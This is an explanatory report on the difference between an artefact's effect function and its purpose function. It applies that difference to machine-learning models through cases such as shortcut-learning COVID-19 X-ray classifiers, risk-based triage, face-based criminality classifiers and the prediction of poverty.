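Suppose a window reduces noise by 30 decibels, and the person in the bedroom behind it can sleep as long as the noise there stays below 35. With 60 decibels of traffic outside, the bedroom gets 30 and she sleeps. Then the council opens a new road, and the noise outside rises to 75. The window still takes off 30, so the bedroom now gets 45. The window controls noise as well as before if that means reducing it by 30 decibels, but if it means keeping the bedroom quiet, the window no longer does so and we have a misalignment.

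"Providing view" can be split in the same way. The effect is that clear glass lets through light from whatever is outside. If a neighbour builds a wall a metre away, the glass lets through light from the wall just as well, but the person inside has lost her view of the garden.

One way to distinguish effect from purpose is to imagine a change in the surroundings that leaves the artefact alone, and ask whether the artefact would still fulfil the function. This test works only if somebody has first stated the conditions under which the artefact is supposed to deliver its effect. For example, noise reduction is an effect of window glass, even though the window will not reduce noise by 30 decibels when it is open.

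De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, deal with the line by building one side of it into their definition of an artefact. They write a technological artefact as

*t* = ⟨*X*, *P*, *a*⟩,

where *X* is its physical structure, *P* is the physical phenomenon that the structure produces, and *a* is its *direct aim*. The *ultimate aim*, *A*, is external to the artefact and does not appear in the definition. In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, *X* includes the main magnet and the coils that correct its field. *P* is the production of an image, which at this stage is only an uninterpreted material object. The direct aim is to produce medical images of a specified quality for a doctor to interpret. The ultimate aim is to examine organs and tissues without cutting the patient open.

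The direct aim corresponds to an effect function and the ultimate aim to a purpose function. De Jong and De Haro add that the ultimate aim can change over time while the artefact remains the same, as long as *X*, *P* and *a* do not change. They also note that a direct aim often only approximates the ultimate aim, but well enough for the circumstances. For example, the scanner's images may meet their specification and show large tumours clearly, but miss some small ones. Misalignment can therefore be a matter of degree, unlike in the example of the painting, which either hangs or falls.

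"Ultimate" is too strong a word, however. Doctors examine organs to treat patients, and patients want treatment so they can get on with their lives. De Jong and De Haro's other example is a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum effects to calculate. They give its ultimate aim as solving certain problems that are intractable for ordinary computers, and then list further things this might make possible, such as faster drug discovery. The ultimate aim is therefore the one outside the artefact that the analyst has chosen to treat as the aim, even though further aims lie beyond it.

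### A function or only a goal

De Jong and De Haro speak of aims rather than functions. Jon Bell distinguishes purpose from function, and one of Vermaas's five layers is the goal, the state of affairs that users are to achieve. There is a good case for following them, because a screwdriver turns screws but does not hang a painting in the same sense, and the painting could be hung without one.

Van Eck and Weber provide some further support. They ask why somebody produced the computer mouse. Answering that its designer, Douglas Engelbart, ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen is true but not very informative. A satisfactory explanation would include his goal, his use plan, his grounds for thinking that the plan would work and the people he told about it. They argue that the word "function" adds nothing to such an explanation.

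Vermaas has proposed a general meaning of "function" that covers purposes. In this sense, a function is a desired state of affairs in the world, such as a painting hanging on a wall, or a sequence of such states, that results from states of affairs involving the device. The word is also useful in practice because it implies that somebody has assigned the function to this artefact and may judge the artefact by it, whereas people have many goals that they do not expect a given artefact, such as a screwdriver, to serve.

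Which usage is better depends partly on what engineers should do about the word "function" in general. Vermaas considers four responses, which have different drawbacks.

Analysing the existing meanings of "function" will not lead engineers to a single meaning, because some engineering proposals for describing functions need more than one to work. Deng's proposal, for example, uses both purpose functions and action functions. Erden and colleagues surveyed 18 proposals and found that not all of them were compatible. Vermaas compares the search for a single meaning with Max Planck's account of how physics became unified. Physicists once defined colours by reference to human vision, and they made progress by removing such references.

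Alternatively, somebody could impose a meaning. Researchers in formal ontology, who write precise definitions of general concepts, have tried to do this, but it is difficult to get engineers to accept the result. Kitamura and Mizoguchi carefully defined function as a role that a behaviour plays in a context of human intentions, and Erden and colleagues simply included this as one of their 18 definitions. If engineers did accept that "function" meant only intended behaviour, they would have to call purpose functions goals. Gero's method would no longer contain functions, although engineers could use it exactly as before.

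A third response is to keep the existing meanings and add an overarching one, such as Vermaas's desired state of affairs. This meaning covers what effects and purposes have in common, so a reader cannot tell from it which of the two an engineer has written down. Vermaas does not intend it to replace the other meanings, and treating it as the only true meaning would be the first response again.

The remaining response is to accept that the meanings of "function" have no common core. Wittgenstein argued that this is true of games. Some have winners and some have several players, but no feature is common to all games, and only overlapping similarities connect them. If "function" is also such a *family resemblance* concept, engineers can continue as they are, but there is no longer an obvious criterion for what counts as a functional description. Vermaas suggests that functional descriptions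 could instead share the role of relating goals to structures in a way that engineers from different disciplines can follow.

Vermaas argues that if engineers accept several meanings of "function", each functional description must state which one it uses. He would prefer a single fixed meaning for archives that are meant to last. Some devices remain in service for more than 20 years, and the people who take them apart usually didn't build them, so a misunderstanding could be dangerous with nuclear technology.

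The distinction between effect and purpose functions is compatible with the last two responses, and it supplies the statement that Vermaas asks for. He notes that engineers could easily have adopted separate names like these but have not, and he suggests that letting the meaning of "function" shift helps them while they are designing. But that flexibility does harm when someone wants to know whether a finished artefact is any good. If a painting falls, the customer can correctly say that the screwdriver did not fulfil its function, and the manufacturer can point to the tight screw and say, also correctly, that it did.

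### What the user of the distinction has to decide

To get any further, the customer and the manufacturer have to agree on four things that the definitions do not settle: whose purpose they are discussing, what use plan goes with it, what the artefact is, and under what conditions it should deliver its effect.

Whether a failure is a misalignment or a malfunction can depend on which object is treated as the artefact. Suppose a shop sells the screwdriver with screws and a hook as a picture-hanging kit. The fallen painting is a misalignment if the artefact is the screwdriver. If the artefact is the kit, holding up a painting is its effect, so the fall is a malfunction unless the instructions exclude soft plaster. The wall and the screw are the same under both descriptions, but the customer has a much better case against the seller of the kit than against the maker of the screwdriver.

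Finally, they have to choose which end in the chain counts as the purpose. "A tight screw" is too near because it only repeats the effect, and a purpose that is fulfilled whenever the effect occurs can never reveal a misalignment. "A pleasant home" is too far because so much else contributes to it that the screwdriver hardly matters. "The painting stays on the wall" is about right because a tight screw makes it more likely without guaranteeing it, and anybody can check whether it has happened.

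People do not always have such a definite purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many engineering problems are ill-defined. The people who find a situation unsatisfactory often cannot specify one they would prefer, and it may not be obvious that any artefact would help. An engineer can still state an effect function precisely and build something that delivers it, but there is no purpose function to compare it with until somebody formulates one. The people with the problem may not recognise that purpose as what they wanted.

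## Effect and purpose in a prediction or classification model

The effect function of a machine-learning model is usually a prediction or a classification, and people may want the same prediction for several purposes. In the hospital example, a surgeon could use the mole model's output to decide which moles to remove, and a receptionist could use it to decide which patients see a specialist first. An estimate may be good enough for the receptionist's purpose but not for the surgeon's.

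Models also differ from screwdrivers in how people make them. An engineer works out how a motor will turn a screw before building the tool. A model's parameters come from training, so its developers can get the effect they specified without knowing how the model produces it.

### A model in five layers

Vermaas devised his five layers for physical devices, and Ratti and Zuchowski do not use them. The last column of this table is therefore a reconstruction made for this report.

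| Layer | Electric screwdriver | Model for moles |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Battery, motor, gears and chuck | The parameters and the formula that contains them |
| Behaviour | The motor draws current, turns the bit and grows warm | The output for every image that anybody might put in |
| Function | Turn a screw | Predict the target, which is whether the mole is malignant |
| Action | The user sets the bit in the screw and pulls the trigger | The surgeon removes every mole with an output above the threshold |
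| Goal | Two boards hold together | Patients do not die of melanoma, and few lose harmless moles |

The function row contains the model's effect function, and the goal row contains its purpose function.

Ratti would add to the structure the training data, the learning procedure, and the standards that developers follow when they put these together. That makes sense for investigating how a system came to be unfair, for instance. But the hospital runs only the finished model, so the table leaves out the training data, just as it leaves out the factory that made the screwdriver.

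The model's behaviour includes much more than its function. The model returns a number for a sharp photograph of a mole, but also for a blurred one, or for one of a tattoo or a cat. The developers want correct numbers for moles and probably never considered photographs of cats.

Developers of a model skip the behaviour layer. They go almost directly from the function to the structure by choosing a target, collecting labels and running the training procedure. Engineers who use Stone and Wood's functional basis also skip behaviour, but their functions still describe the flows of energy and material, whereas in machine learning usually nobody describes the behaviour at all.

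### Right labels by the wrong route

Suppose the training data consist of *n* images, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, with labels *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*n*</sub>. Training looks for parameters θ such that

*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≈ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for *i* = 1, …, *n*.

This says nothing about any other image. Many different mappings satisfy it, and they can disagree about the next patient.

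For example, suppose the hospital's photographers put a ruler next to every malignant mole and never next to a benign one. A mapping that detects rulers then has as low a loss as one that detects cancer. Developers usually keep some images out of training and test the model on them, but this doesn't reveal the problem if the rulers are in the test images too. Researchers call a feature like the ruler a *shortcut*.

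Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published models that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated how such models worked. They had to build their own versions because the groups had generally published instructions for making their models, not the trained models. Training involves some randomness, so one set of instructions can lead to "a whole range of models", as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. He and his colleagues therefore built and examined hundreds.

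They put together two datasets.

| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one hospital in the United States | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

DeGrave and colleagues built Dataset I to resemble the data used for the published models. All the positive images come from one collection and all the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicts the disease perfectly. They call this *worst-case confounding*. They expected Dataset II to be less confounded, because its images came from one region and had been published by one research team.

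DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on new images from both. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models trained on one dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on images from the same dataset but only 0.76 on images from the other. Models trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on images from that dataset and 0.70 on images from the first.

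DeGrave and colleagues say that the models trained on Dataset I lost half of their predictive performance, which makes sense if performance is measured by how far the AUC is above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. A news article from their department (Allen School, 2021) reports that accuracy fell by half, but this cannot be right for the AUC, because halving 0.99 would leave the models no better than guessing.

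Performance could have dropped because the models used shortcuts, but also because the two datasets represented different tasks, since X-rays in scientific publications probably show the disease more clearly than those of typical patients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap in performance remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

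They then looked for the shortcuts with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image or the letters that radiographers add to show the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections.

To check this, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The model's output probability for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. The positive image's changed much less, from over 99.99 per cent to about 99 per cent, so the model was also using something else in that image. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size nearly always had a smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the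 output.

Testing a model in a new hospital might not reveal such shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model can do better than chance in both by predicting the disease more often for men, without detecting any sign of it. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

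These results concern models from 2020, which probably affected few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anybody used it for treatment.

Better data seem to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports tests for two possible shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. The tests found both in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that collecting more images may not be enough. The problem also extends beyond COVID-19.

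### Malfunction or misalignment

The X-ray models were supposed to detect COVID-19 in patients. If their developers meant them to do this in any hospital, a model that fails in a new hospital has malfunctioned, because it does not perform its effect function. If the developers meant them only for images from the original collections, the models did not malfunction, but they had little use, because those patients' diagnoses were already known.

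DeGrave and colleagues mention two purposes for such models: guiding the care of patients where laboratory tests are scarce, and checking negative test results that doctors suspect are wrong. A model that gave the right answer in every hospital would presumably have helped with both, so the models' main fault was a malfunction rather than a misalignment.

Developers can tell a fault in the model's outputs from a misalignment by asking whether the purpose would be fulfilled if the model performed its effect function perfectly. If it would, the fault lies in the outputs, and better data or training may fix it. If it would not, making the model more accurate will not remove the misalignment. The developers need to choose a different target, or the users need to do something different with the output.

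A model that reaches its answers in the wrong way can also be misaligned when those answers are as accurate as required. In the Allen School's article, DeGrave imagines a system that recognises from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infers that the disease is more likely. He says that this shortcut "is not wrong per se", because the disease was more common in older patients. But the doctor already knows the patient's age.

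Suppose that 10 per cent of patients in a clinic have the disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and that being elderly triples the odds. For an elderly patient, a doctor starts from odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 per cent. The model's output for the X-ray then triples the odds again, and the doctor, who takes this as new evidence from the lungs, arrives at 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. The output is correct for somebody who knows nothing else about the patient, but it misleads the doctor, who has already taken age into account and now counts it twice. Nobody could learn this from a description of the model's effect as "detects COVID-19".

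### Ranking people by risk

Misalignment can be even harder to notice when the model uses no shortcut. A common purpose of prediction is to decide whom to help. For instance, a hospital may predict which patients will fall seriously ill and offer those at the highest risk a place in a support programme. A better prediction may not lead to better use of the places, though it is natural to assume that it does.

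Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, provide a formula that shows when this is true. Let *X*<sub>0</sub> be the decision, *Y* the outcome and π(*X*<sub>0</sub>, *Y*) the payoff. A change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/d*X*<sub>0</sub> = ∂π/∂*X*<sub>0</sub> + (∂π/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*<sub>0</sub>).

The first term is what the decision is worth directly, given the outcome, and to calculate it we have to predict *Y*. The second term is what the decision is worth because it changes the outcome, and to calculate it we have to know what the decision causes.

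Their examples are an umbrella and a rain dance. Taking an umbrella does not affect whether it rains, so the second term is zero and we need only a good weather forecast to decide whether to take one. A rain dance is worth doing only if it brings rain, so the first term is zero. We cannot learn from a drought forecast, however accurate, whether dancing would end the drought.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements, which are painful and take months to recover from. The operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They took the records of 98,090 patients who had such an operation in 2010 and were insured by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They trained a model on two thirds of the records to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the rest.

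About 4 per cent of all the patients died in that period. Among the 1 per cent whom the model ranked as most at risk, 43.5 per cent died. (This is the figure in their table. Their text gives 56 per cent, but the lower figure fits better with their statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile operations.)

They took two precautions that help to show that predicting death serves the purpose of avoiding futile operations. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, in which case the second term of the formula would matter. They also considered whether the patients most at risk might gain the most from a new joint. Doctor visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that these patients would not gain the most.

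If Medicare acted on the predictions by moving operations from the riskiest 10 per cent of patients to other eligible patients, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that it would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

The support programme is more like the rain dance, since its whole point is to change what happens to people. We can restate the causal term with two probabilities, which are not in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the probability that a person with characteristics *x* has a bad outcome without help, and *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) the probability with help. If a group *S* of people receive places, the expected number of bad outcomes that the programme prevents is

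Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *S*</sub> [*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)].

The programme prevents as many bad outcomes as possible if its places go to the people for whom *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is largest. A risk model ranks people by *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*), which can give a very different order.

Here is an invented example with 100 places and 300 people.

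| Group | People | Risk without help | Risk with help | Bad outcomes prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| B | 200 | 40% | 20% | 20 |

A risk model that perfectly estimates *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) ranks everybody in group A above everybody in group B. If the hospital follows this ranking, the programme prevents 5 bad outcomes. Giving all the places to people in group B would prevent 20. Even a lottery would prevent 15 on average, because about a third of the places would go to group A and two thirds to group B.

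The model has not malfunctioned, since its estimates of risk are perfect. The misalignment would also be invisible in any test of its accuracy.

Ranking people by risk is sometimes right, because it can give the same order as ranking them by benefit. The two rankings agree if help reduces everybody's risk by the same proportion, say a quarter, since the people at the highest risk then benefit most. They also agree if help removes the risk completely, because *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is then zero. This may be why Kleinberg and colleagues can treat a judge's decision whether to detain somebody before trial as a prediction problem. A person in jail can hardly commit a crime outside it, so detention prevents roughly the crimes that the person would have committed if released.

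The hospital's purpose might instead be to help the people in the greatest danger, because it thinks they have the strongest claim to help, even if the help does less for them. The risk model serves that purpose well. So we cannot say that the model is misaligned until the hospital has said whether it wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible or to give priority to those who are worst off. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a later study of judges' decisions by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, makes a similar point about predictions in general. To get value from them, people have to be clear about how a prediction leads to a decision, what counts as a payoff, and what would have happened under a different decision.

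### The learning ensemble

In a preprint, Ratti and Zuchowski propose a way to record the information users would need to catch such problems.

The argument starts from an analogy with medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical knowledge of drugs is often associationist, atheoretic and opaque. Doctors may know that patients who take a drug tend to get better, without having a theory that predicts this or knowing the mechanism behind it. Machine-learning models have the same three features. Medical researchers can still find out which drugs to rely on, so perhaps developers of models can learn from their methods.

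Ratti and Zuchowski call this a *generative* analogy, one that suggests a way of doing research. They contrast it with analogies that predict a property, such as Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that Mars might be inhabited because it resembles the Earth in other ways. They follow the example of the physicist George Gamow, who gave biologists an approach to try by treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating between a four-letter alphabet and a twenty-letter one.

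This is a fairly modest claim. Clinical trials do not follow logically from the three features of medical knowledge, but experience has shown that they work for drugs, and something similar may work for models. Generative analogies can fail, as Lord Kelvin's comparison of atoms with vortices did. Ratti and Zuchowski illustrate their proposal with models that had already gone wrong, and do not describe a case in which developers used it from the start.

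They want to imitate *clinical translation*, the process that turns a promising molecule into a usable treatment. London and Jonathan Kimmelman hold that this process mainly produces information, since a drug is therapeutic only under certain conditions. They call the organised information an *intervention ensemble*. It covers the treatment (such as the dose and its timing), the population (such as who should not take the drug) and the outcome (such as what counts as recovery, and after how long). Researchers vary these to find the best values and the limits beyond which the drug no longer helps. A doctor can then judge whether a particular patient falls within the limits.

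The equivalent for a model is the *learning ensemble*, which also has three dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what it contains |
|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Who is to use the system, what hardware and software it needs, where its data came from and how good they are |
| Performance | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them, the uncertainty of each output, results for subgroups of patients |
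| Function | The effect function and the purpose function, evidence that the effect furthers the purpose, and how both fit the knowledge and norms of the field |

A learning ensemble is meant to support two kinds of reliability. *Ensemble-reliability* is a system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context, and *use-reliability* is the same disposition in a new context. The model for moles might be ensemble-reliable in the clinic that supplied its photographs. A family doctor who photographs moles with her phone would need to compare her circumstances with the recorded ones before expecting the model to be use-reliable.

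The information can support reliability through what Ratti and Zuchowski call positive and negative mechanisms. In a positive mechanism, it gives users a reason to believe that the outputs will be adequate. For example, data from several hospitals make it more likely that a model has learned stable patterns rather than the peculiarities of one source. In a negative mechanism, the information gives users a reason to believe that the developers have avoided a known failure. If saliency maps do not highlight the rulers, we can worry less about that shortcut, but this only shows that the model is more reliable than it would otherwise be.

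Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that more diverse sources and a clearer specification of the data could have made the COVID-19 shortcuts less likely. Diversity alone would not have been enough, because the positive images in Dataset I already came from many places, none of which contributed negative images. In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek advise that each hospital should contribute images both with and without the disease.

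The three dimensions depend on each other, because the right measure of performance depends partly on the purpose. In the invented hospital with 1,000 new moles, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the number of needless operations from 20 to 100. *Specificity*, the share of benign moles that the model classifies as benign, falls only from 98 to 89 per cent, while *precision*, the share of moles classified as malignant that are malignant, falls from 67 to 32 per cent. Precision is calculated without the hundreds of correctly classified benign moles, so the extra operations lower it much more.

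Ratti and Zuchowski recommend measures such as specificity for diagnosis, where healthy and sick patients both matter. They recommend measures such as precision for finding mentions of a disease in patient records, where most entries contain none, so correct rejections are not very informative.

Ratti and Zuchowski also argue that their framework makes it unnecessary to understand how a model works internally, since the aim is to manage the risks of opacity, not to remove it. DeGrave and colleagues, however, want methods that explain a model's outputs to be a condition of clinical use. The X-ray study gives some support to both positions. The researchers could show that the letters mattered by swapping them, without looking inside the model, but they needed saliency maps to identify the letters as worth swapping. Ratti and Zuchowski include explanation tools among the components of a learning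 ensemble, so their description of transparency as "redundant" seems too strong.

The functional dimension is where the distinction between effect and purpose comes in. According to Ratti and Zuchowski, three things can go wrong with it:

1. The purpose function is misleading, because it conflicts with the knowledge or norms of the field. Their example is detecting criminals from photographs of faces.
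2. The effect function does not fit the context of the purpose function, as when researchers treat the measurement of poverty as a matter of prediction.
3. The effect function cannot contribute to the purpose function. Here the example is a model that ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of death and was meant to help with triage.

Misalignment is clearest in the third case. In the first case the purpose is flawed, so a model that served it better would not be an improvement.

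The third case is too narrow as described. In the example with 100 places, ranking by risk does contribute to the purpose, since it prevents 5 bad outcomes, but a lottery would prevent 15. A better test is whether the effect furthers the purpose more than the available alternatives do.

Ratti and Zuchowski define *reliability* in terms of "adequate" outputs. Their argument needs "adequate" to mean adequate for the model's purpose, in which case nobody can say whether a model is reliable without knowing what it is for. If "adequate" meant only accurate, the risk model in the example would be perfectly reliable, and the functional dimension would add nothing to the concept of reliability.

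That reading also makes the purpose relevant to use-reliability. In their summary of the learning ensemble, Ratti and Zuchowski connect the functional components only with ensemble-reliability, but in their text they give a good reason to connect them with use-reliability too. A model built to inform doctors' decisions may not be reliable in a hospital that wants it to make those decisions, even if the patients and equipment are the same.

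## Purposes that a field's knowledge or norms do not support

A model can classify its test data almost perfectly and still be useless if its purpose conflicts with what a field knows or how the field judges results. Ratti and Zuchowski give three examples.

| Case | Effect function | Purpose function | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Classify photographs as criminal or non-criminal | Detect criminality | Theories of crime do not support the purpose |
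| Poverty | Predict the result of a poverty survey | Measure poverty | Calling the task prediction hides questions about the survey |
| Cancer | Find each cancer's microbial signature | Explain how cancer develops | Many of the microbes make no biological sense |

They attribute the problem to the purpose itself in the case of faces, and to a poor fit between the effect and the context of the purpose in the cases of poverty and cancer. The details of the cases only partly support this classification.

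### Criminality from faces

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, present classifiers trained on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. They took 1,126 photographs of "non-criminals" from the internet. The other 730 showed "criminals", but 330 of these men were only wanted suspects whose photographs the authorities had published. A city police department supplied the rest. The paper divides the 730 into 235 violent offenders and 536 others, which adds up to 771. They cropped each photograph to the face, converted it to greyscale and reduced it to 80 by 80 pixels.

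Their best classifier, a neural network, classified 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly and had an AUC of 0.954. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct 61 per cent of the time. They also reported that the curve of the upper lip and two other measurements differed between criminals and non-criminals, and they proposed a "law of normality", according to which the faces of law-abiding people resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do.

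To check that the network had not just memorised the photographs, they assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They also added visual noise to hide any traces left by particular cameras, and the network still reached 76.88 per cent at the highest noise level.

Neither check rules out a shortcut. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the source of the photograph as well as to the face, so a network that merely recognised police photographs would also have fallen to about 50 per cent. Adding noise hides the camera's traces but not other cues, such as a man's expression.

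*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that all the criminals' photographs came from the authorities and all the others from the web. DeGrave and colleagues found the same worst-case confounding in the COVID-19 X-rays. Some critics thought the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles, only more relaxed faces, and that most of the non-criminals' photographs came from the websites of organisations such as law firms. But a man may well look more relaxed in a portrait for his firm's website than in one for a government document.

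Bowyer and colleagues also showed how easily such a result can arise. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish 1,721 police mugshots from 1,721 photographs in a public collection of faces, keeping 40 per cent of the images for testing. It correctly classified 95.86 per cent of the test images. They then tested it on 689 photographs from another collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it classified 63 per cent of them as criminals. They modelled this experiment on a different study, which had reported 97 per cent accuracy and whose authors later agreed to retract it. The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence against a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network used one.

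Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as the truth about criminality was "a serious oversight". They had not controlled for social and economic status either, and they guessed that accuracy would drop if they did. They opposed any practical use of their method, and gave a calculation to show why. Let *C* mean that a man is a criminal and + that the network says so. With a hit rate of 89 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent and a Chinese crime rate of 0.36 per cent,

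*P*(*C* | +) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044.

Even if the network worked as well as they reported, about 96 of every 100 men it picked out would be innocent.

Better photographs might remove the shortcuts, but they would not answer Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft, holds that we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. The evidence for reliability includes its technical performance, its connections with scientific knowledge, and the scrutiny of the research community. Wu and Zhang offer only technical performance. Their categories, "criminal" and "non-criminal", have no connection with psychological or social research on crime, or with the laws that decide what a crime is. (Durán describes their classifier as about 95 per cent accurate, which confuses the AUC with accuracy, but his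 argument doesn't depend on the number.)

He compares the classifier to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but misdescribed how they move. Accuracy without a correct theory can serve some purposes, such as finding Mars in the sky, but it cannot support the claim to have discovered a law about criminals' faces.

Durán accepts some AI systems that analyse faces. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) argue in *From understanding to justifying* that we can be justified in believing AI systems that compare faces as forensic evidence, partly because faces carry information about who somebody is. Nobody has established a similar link between faces and crime.

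Bowyer and colleagues illustrate the conceptual difficulty with five photographs of one person, taken before he ever thought of committing a crime, after he decided to commit one, after he committed it, during his prison sentence and after his release. The developer must decide which of them to label "criminal". Labelling all five implies that his face showed from the start what he would do. Labelling only some of them implies that deciding on a crime, committing it or being convicted changes a person's face.

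This is a strong argument against treating criminality as a trait that a camera could record, but a developer could avoid it by choosing a narrower target, such as whether a court has convicted the man pictured by a given date. Every photograph would then have a correct label, which faces might predict slightly. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study in which people, shown photographs from a single source, did a little better than chance. Poverty might leave marks on a face and also make arrest more likely, or juries might distrust certain faces. A model that exploited such patterns would predict convictions without detecting any disposition to crime.

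### An impossible effect or a bad purpose

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, sorted 283 reported cases of harm from AI failures by cause. They classify detecting criminality from appearance as an "impossible task", one that no AI system could ever perform, and they distinguish two kinds of impossibility. A task is conceptually impossible if there is no plausible connection between the data and the target, as with faces and criminality. It is practically impossible if the necessary data do not exist. Their example is predictive policing, which would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but the police have records only of crimes that people report or officers notice.

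Raji and colleagues locate the fault in the task, and so in the effect function. Ratti and Zuchowski locate it in the purpose function, but they describe the purpose as "detecting criminality", which does little more than repeat the effect. The developers of a similar system at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that it was meant to help the police prevent crime. Few people object to that purpose, so if this is what the system is for, the fault is that it cannot produce its intended effect.

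Like Baker's amulet, the classifier could not have succeeded however well its makers built it. Its failure counts as a malfunction under the broad definition used so far, although Baker would not call it one. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls such systems "Impossible AI" and wants campaigners for regulation to focus on their impossibility. This may be difficult because, as Raji and colleagues admit, arguments that a task is impossible sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and critics may still need evidence of more ordinary failures.

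If the police wanted to use a classifier to detain innocent men because their faces resembled those of convicts, that purpose would conflict with basic legal norms however accurate the classifier was.

According to their reply, Wu and Zhang had another purpose, which was to find out whether a machine could reproduce people's first impressions of a stranger. For that, they should have labelled each photograph with people's impressions of the face, but they used criminal status instead. The psychologist Alexander Todorov, whom they cite, models such impressions and sharply criticises the idea that they are accurate. Even a perfect predictor of criminal status would not show what impression a face makes, so their classifier is misaligned relative to this purpose.

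### Poverty as something to predict

Measuring poverty usually requires a survey of households, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore train models to predict the survey's results from cheaper data, such as satellite images. Mussgnug (2022) argues in *The Predictive Reframing of Machine Learning Applications* that calling this task prediction changes its aim from measuring poverty to predicting a measurement that somebody else has made.

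A simple equation makes the difference clear. Let *W* be how well off a village really is, *S* its score in the survey and *M* the model's output, all on the same scale. Then

*M* − *W* = (*M* − *S*) + (*S* − *W*).

Developers can calculate *M* − *S* for every village in their test data, and they report it as the model's error. They cannot calculate *S* − *W*, because nobody has a list of how well off the villages really are. Researchers who design surveys instead have to argue about whether to count income, spending or possessions, and whether owning a motorbike indicates the same wealth in a city as in a mountain village. These are questions about *validity*, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A developer who uses the survey scores as labels can train and test a model without considering these questions.

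Mussgnug also warns that framing the task this way obscures how the model's errors may be related to real poverty. In an invented example, an agency sends aid to every village that scores below 20.

| Village | Survey score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 | 23 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 55 |

Both models are off by 5 points in every village, so their average error is the same. With model A, the agency helps villages 1 and 2, as it would with the survey. With model B, it helps no villages, because the model overestimates the wealth of the poor villages.

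A model's estimates can also become less accurate over time. Suppose a model has learned to recognise prosperous villages by their metal roofs, and the government then gives every household a metal roof. The model's estimates of prosperity rise, although people have no more to eat. The developers will not notice the error until somebody repeats the expensive survey that the model was meant to replace.

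A perfect predictor of the survey would solve both problems, since *M* − *S* would always be zero, but it would share any faults in the survey. If the survey misses much of what makes people poor, the predictor is misaligned with the purpose of measuring poverty.

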